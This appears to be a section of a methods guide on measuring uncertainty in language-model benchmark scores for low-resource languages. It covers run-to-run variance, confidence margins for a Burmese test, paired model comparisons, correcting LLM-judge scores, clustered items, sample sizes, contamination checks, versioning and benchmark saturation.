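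In an example by Miller, the model's chance of success varies evenly between 0 and 1 across items, so the variance between items (V) is 1/12 and the average variance between runs on the same item (R) is 1/6. Running the benchmark twice then cuts the variance of the average score by a third and running it four times cuts it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, only to get steadier scores, because this changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between items.

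### The Burmese score of GPT-5

Aung and colleagues give GPT-5 a score of 81.37 ± 0.47 for Burmese question answering, averaged over eight runs. The test has 120 questions with four options each. If the score is rescaled so that guessing gives 0, the margin for the choice of items works out as follows:

1. The raw accuracy is 25 + 0.75 × 81.37, or about 86.0%.
2. The standard error is √(0.86 × 0.14 ÷ 120), or about 3.2 percentage points.
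3. On the reported scale, this is 3.2 ÷ 0.75, or about 4.2 points.
4. The 95% margin is 1.96 × 4.2, or about 8 points.

The Wilson interval is about 72 to 88. Averaging eight runs hardly narrows it, because GPT-5 gave nearly the same number of correct answers each time. Treating the 8 × 120 answers as 960 independent questions would wrongly give a margin of only 3 points.

The calculation depends on the rescaling rule. Aung and colleagues print no formula but refer to *SEA-HELM*, which describes the rule in words as adjusting for the random baseline and then rescaling to 0–100. In their results, two models have question-answering scores of 47.78 and 80.00, each with a margin of ± 0.00, so they presumably got the same number of questions right in every run. With a baseline of 25%, these scores correspond to 73 and 102 correct answers out of 120. Without rescaling, 47.78 would correspond to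 57.3 correct answers, which is impossible if the number is the same in every run. Aung and colleagues therefore very probably used the assumed rule.

These margins of zero also show that the published figures leave out variation between items, since no test of 120 questions can measure accuracy exactly. Aung and colleagues do not define the ± sign, but the margins are probably confidence intervals for repeated runs, which co-author Jian Gang Ngui had announced in a 2025 talk, *SEA-HELM Framework and Leaderboard*.

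The ± ranges can easily mislead readers who take them for the full uncertainty. Qwen 3 235B Thinking scored 82.44 ± 0.58, ahead of GPT-5 by about one question out of 120, but it looks reliably better because the two models' ranges do not overlap.

According to *SEA-LION-v4.8*, the suite now averages each item's score over eight runs, then estimates how much the score varies by bootstrapping, which means drawing 2,000 random samples of the items with repeats allowed. The resulting margins now include variation between items, although that report's tables give only the scores. Arawjo warns that bootstrapping is unreliable on small tests, as do Bowyer and colleagues, so the margins may still be a little too narrow for the 120 Burmese questions and 100 summaries.

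### Comparing two models on the same items

Two models with overlapping margins can still differ reliably if they answered the same questions. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, say nothing about which is better. Suppose that models A and B answer 120 questions:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 80 | 15 |
| A wrong | 5 | 20 |

A has 95 correct answers and B has 85, a difference of 10 ÷ 120, or 8.3 percentage points. If b is the number of questions only A got right and c the number only B got right, the standard error of the difference is:

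√(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n = √(20 − 100 ÷ 120) ÷ 120 ≈ 3.6 percentage points

The 95% range is therefore about 1 to 15 points in A's favour. If the models had answered different sets of 120 questions, the standard error would be 5.6 points, and the range would include zero. The paired result is consistent with an exact calculation, which shows that if the models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would occur only about 4% of the time.

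For paired right-or-wrong scores on small tests, Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price interval, which adds 1 to each of the two counts and 2 to the number of items. Here the interval is 0.8 to 15.6 points, which is weak evidence for A.

The evidence for a difference between models A and B is weaker if they are only two of many models being compared. Ten models form 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally good, about two of those pairs would show a "significant" difference at the 5% level. A team should decide beforehand which comparisons matter, or use a stricter threshold for each one.

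To make paired comparisons possible, the team has to publish every model's result on every item. Two overall accuracies are not enough.

### Scores given by a judge model

An LLM judge adds another source of error, which the usual margin does not include. Arawjo warns researchers never to run statistical tests directly on a judge's scores, even when the judge agrees well with people. In simulations with many common measures of agreement, false findings were most frequent when agreement was "almost perfect".

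An LLM judge's scores can be corrected by having native speakers score a random sample of the replies. Suppose the judge accepts 80% of 500 replies. In a random sample of another 100, the judge accepts 82 and native speakers accept 74. The judge's acceptance rate is 8 percentage points too high in the sample, so the corrected figure for the 500 replies is 72%.

The margin of error has to account for both samples. If the judge accepted 10 replies that the speakers rejected and rejected 2 that the speakers accepted, the margin is about 7.5 points, compared with 3.5 for the judge's scores alone. The corrected range of 64.5% to 79.5% excludes the judge's original 80%. Arawjo's software does not allow such a correction with fewer than 15 human labels.

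### Several questions about one passage

The formulas so far assume independent items. Questions about the same passage, called a cluster, are not independent, because a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. If each passage has m questions and the correlation between results on the same passage is r, the variance is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1) × r.

If the Kelmari reading test had 500 questions with four to a passage and a correlation of 0.3, the factor would be 1.9. The test would be as informative as 263 independent questions, and at 70% accuracy its margin of error would be 5.5 points instead of 4.0.

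Miller measured the effect on real tests by calculating the correlations from models' answers. The standard error was 1.1 times the simple one on the reading test RACE-H and 3 times on DROP, another reading test. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, it was 1.9 times as large, because a problem that is hard in one language tends to be hard in the others. The same applies to the parallel part of *Global PIQA*, where a model's average over about 13,500 items depends on only 103 questions, each asked in 131 language varieties.

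Native authoring can also create clusters, for example if one writer contributes 100 items about fishing. Bowyer and colleagues found that with few clusters, even the adjusted formula gives ranges that are too narrow. Writing one or two questions for each of many passages is better than writing ten for each of a few.

### How many items a comparison needs

A team can calculate the necessary number of items before it commissions any. The usual aim is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. For two models that answer the same independent items once each, Miller's formula becomes:

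n = 7.85 × (d − δ²) ÷ δ²

Here δ is the difference to be detected, and d is the share of items that only one of the two models gets right. The number 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which comes from the 5% and 80% targets. In the example above, d was 20 ÷ 120, or about 17%.

| Difference to detect | d = 10% | d = 17% | d = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 70 | 120 | 230 |
| 5 points | 310 | 520 | 930 |
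| 3 points | 860 | 1,450 | 2,600 |

To detect a difference of 5 points, a team therefore needs about 300 to 900 items, depending on d, which it can estimate from a pilot with two models. If the models answered different questions and had accuracies of 80% and 75%, each would need about 1,100 items. Miller suggests at least 1,000 questions for new tests. Few low-resource languages have that many checked items in one task, so their benchmarks are better for detecting large differences. The 500 health questions planned for each Kelmari dialect would be just about enough to detect a 5-point difference.

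More items reduce random error but not bias. In the earlier example of a test with 5% wrong answer keys, a model with 90% true accuracy scores about 85.7%. With 100 such items, the 95% range is about 79% to 93%, which includes the true value. With 5,000, the range narrows to about 85% to 87%, which excludes it. A team with money for either 500 more items or a second check of the existing ones should therefore look at its audit before choosing.

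### Public and hidden items

Public questions are easy to inspect but also easy to train on, so Hupkes and Bogoychev keep half of their 500 questions per language hidden. A model that scores much higher on the public half may have trained on it, but the halves also differ in difficulty by design. The public questions come from the most visited Wikipedia pages and the hidden ones from less visited pages, to test how well models handle less familiar topics. A random split would detect contamination better. Even with a random split, a model with about 34% accuracy in one language would need a gap of more than 8 points to make chance an unlikely explanation.

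Hiding items prevents outsiders from finding errors in them. Independent native speakers found most of the faults in the Icelandic tests and in FLORES only because the items were public. A team can reduce this problem by letting a few outside speakers audit the hidden items under a confidentiality agreement. Testing a commercial model over the internet also sends the questions to the company that runs it, so the contract should forbid the company to store them or train on them.

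For the Kelmari health test, the ministry could publish 100 of the 1,000 questions as examples and hide the rest. That leaves 450 per dialect for scoring.

### Licences and records

*Global PIQA* has a Creative Commons licence that lets people share and adapt the data if they credit the source and keep the same licence. It also bans training on the data or on synthetic data derived from the items. Otherwise, a company could have a model write thousands of variations and train on those. A court may not enforce the ban, however, because the standard licence permits adaptation. A team that wants an enforceable ban should get legal advice before release instead of just adding a sentence to a standard licence.

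Reused data comes with its own licence conditions. Aung and colleagues said they would release the Burmese benchmark under the same Creative Commons licence, which allows commercial use. But they list four of the seven source datasets as forbidding commercial use, and the licence of the sentiment data as unknown. A company would have to resolve these conflicts before using the benchmark. Recording the licence of every item lets users leave out the parts they are not allowed to use.

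Good records also make the calculations in this section possible. AIMS's *HELM Thai Exam*, a page in a Stanford catalogue of tests, lists 565 items, an unknown licence and the release of models' answers to individual items. That is useful but gives no information about who checked the questions. An invented record for one Kelmari item could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item and version | Health 0412, version 1.1 |
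| Writer and dialect | Writer 07, highland |
| First draft | Written in Kelmari by hand, on a topic from the hotline |
| Blind answers | Speakers 12 and 15, both matched the key |
| Medical check | Nurse 03 |
| Cluster | Same context as items 0411 and 0413 |
| Answer valid on | 1 March 2027 |
| Changes | Version 1.1: clinic's opening hours updated, blind answers repeated |

Codes protect the contributors' privacy, and the team can separately publish the names of those who agree. The date matters for local questions because a correct answer about a clinic or a voting age can become outdated.

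### Testing for contamination in a small language

Some contamination tests work better in a small language than in English, and others work worse.

The public web text in a small language may be small enough to search completely for benchmark questions. Hong and colleagues found some of KMMLU's questions by searching only one web collection. The team should first convert old encodings and variant spellings to a standard form, or the search will miss copies of Burmese items in the old Zawgyi encoding. For translated items, the team should also search for the English originals, because memorising an English question may help a model answer even a new translation of it.

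Another test gives a model the first half of an item and checks whether it can complete the rest word for word. An exact match is strong evidence of contamination if the wording is hard to guess, but a model can fail the test even if the item was in its training data, especially in a language it writes badly.

After correcting answer keys, maintainers can also use the old ones as an easy test for contamination. A model that matches the faulty answers much more often than other models do was probably trained on the old version.

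The most direct way to check for contamination is to have native speakers write 100 new questions under the original guidelines, then compare each model's scores on the old and new sets. If every model drops by 3 points, the new questions are probably harder. If one drops by 15 while the others drop by 3, it has probably seen the old questions. With 500 old and 100 new questions and an accuracy of 80%, the margin of error for one model's drop is almost 9 points, so this method detects only heavy contamination.

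### Correcting items without losing old scores

Correcting a benchmark's scoring can change the ranking even if no model has changed. In February 2025, the AI platform Hugging Face rescored 3,751 submissions to its leaderboard because the scoring program had rejected correct answers on the MATH-Hard mathematics test over their format. The average on that test rose by 4.66 percentage points, according to *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*, and some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking. Anyone comparing new scores with old ones would have mistaken the correction for an improvement in the models.

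To prevent this, the team gives every release a version number, keeps the old versions available and stores the models' raw replies. What it has to do next depends on the change:

- If only an answer key or the scoring program has changed, the team can rescore the stored replies without running any model again.
- If the wording of a question or prompt template has changed, every model has to answer again.
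- If an old model is no longer available, the team compares it with new ones only on the items whose wording is unchanged.

Suppose version 1.0 has 500 items, and an old model got 400 of them right (80.0%). Native speakers then correct 10 wrong keys and rewrite 10 garbled questions. The model's answers matched 1 of the 10 wrong keys, but they match 8 of the corrected ones. It had got 3 of the garbled questions right. On the 490 items with unchanged wording, it now has 400 − 3 − 1 + 8 = 404 correct answers, or 82.4%. This is comparable with a new model's score on the same 490 items, but not with its score on all 500.

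Larger changes call for a new name. Hong and colleagues called their shortened version of KMMLU "KMMLU-Redux", so readers are unlikely to confuse the two scores. The South-East Asian suite kept its name when it added two languages and replaced single runs with eight. It also added a version of its Filipino culture test, KALAHI, in which models write their own answers for an LLM judge to score instead of choosing from given ones. This task is different and probably harder, so a lower Filipino culture score in the new suite would not mean that a model had got worse.

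A version number is useful only if others can rerun that version. HELM's *Reproducing Leaderboards*, the instructions for a large Stanford test suite, points to separate configuration files for each leaderboard version. For a leaderboard that changes continuously, a paper should at least give the date of its scores, as *SEA-LION-v4.8* does.

### When a benchmark is saturated

A benchmark is saturated when it can no longer separate the best models. This can happen below 100%, because wrong answer keys and ambiguous questions limit how high a good model can score. If faulty labels explain why strong and weak models score about the same in Burmese sentiment analysis, that test is saturated at half the maximum score. Native speakers should therefore check the answers marked wrong for the best models before the team concludes that models can still improve.

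Saturation also depends on the language. Some models average more than 90% over all the languages in *Global PIQA*, but on its parallel questions, even the best commercial model scores 68 percentage points lower in its worst language than in its best. A team that retired the benchmark because of the high average would lose it in the languages where it is most needed.

A saturated test can still show that a new version of a model is worse, or that a small model is not good enough. For the Kelmari ministry, a score of 98% on real patients' questions would be good news and no reason to make the test harder. A developer who needs to measure further progress can add a separate set of harder items, with its own score, and leave the old set unchanged.
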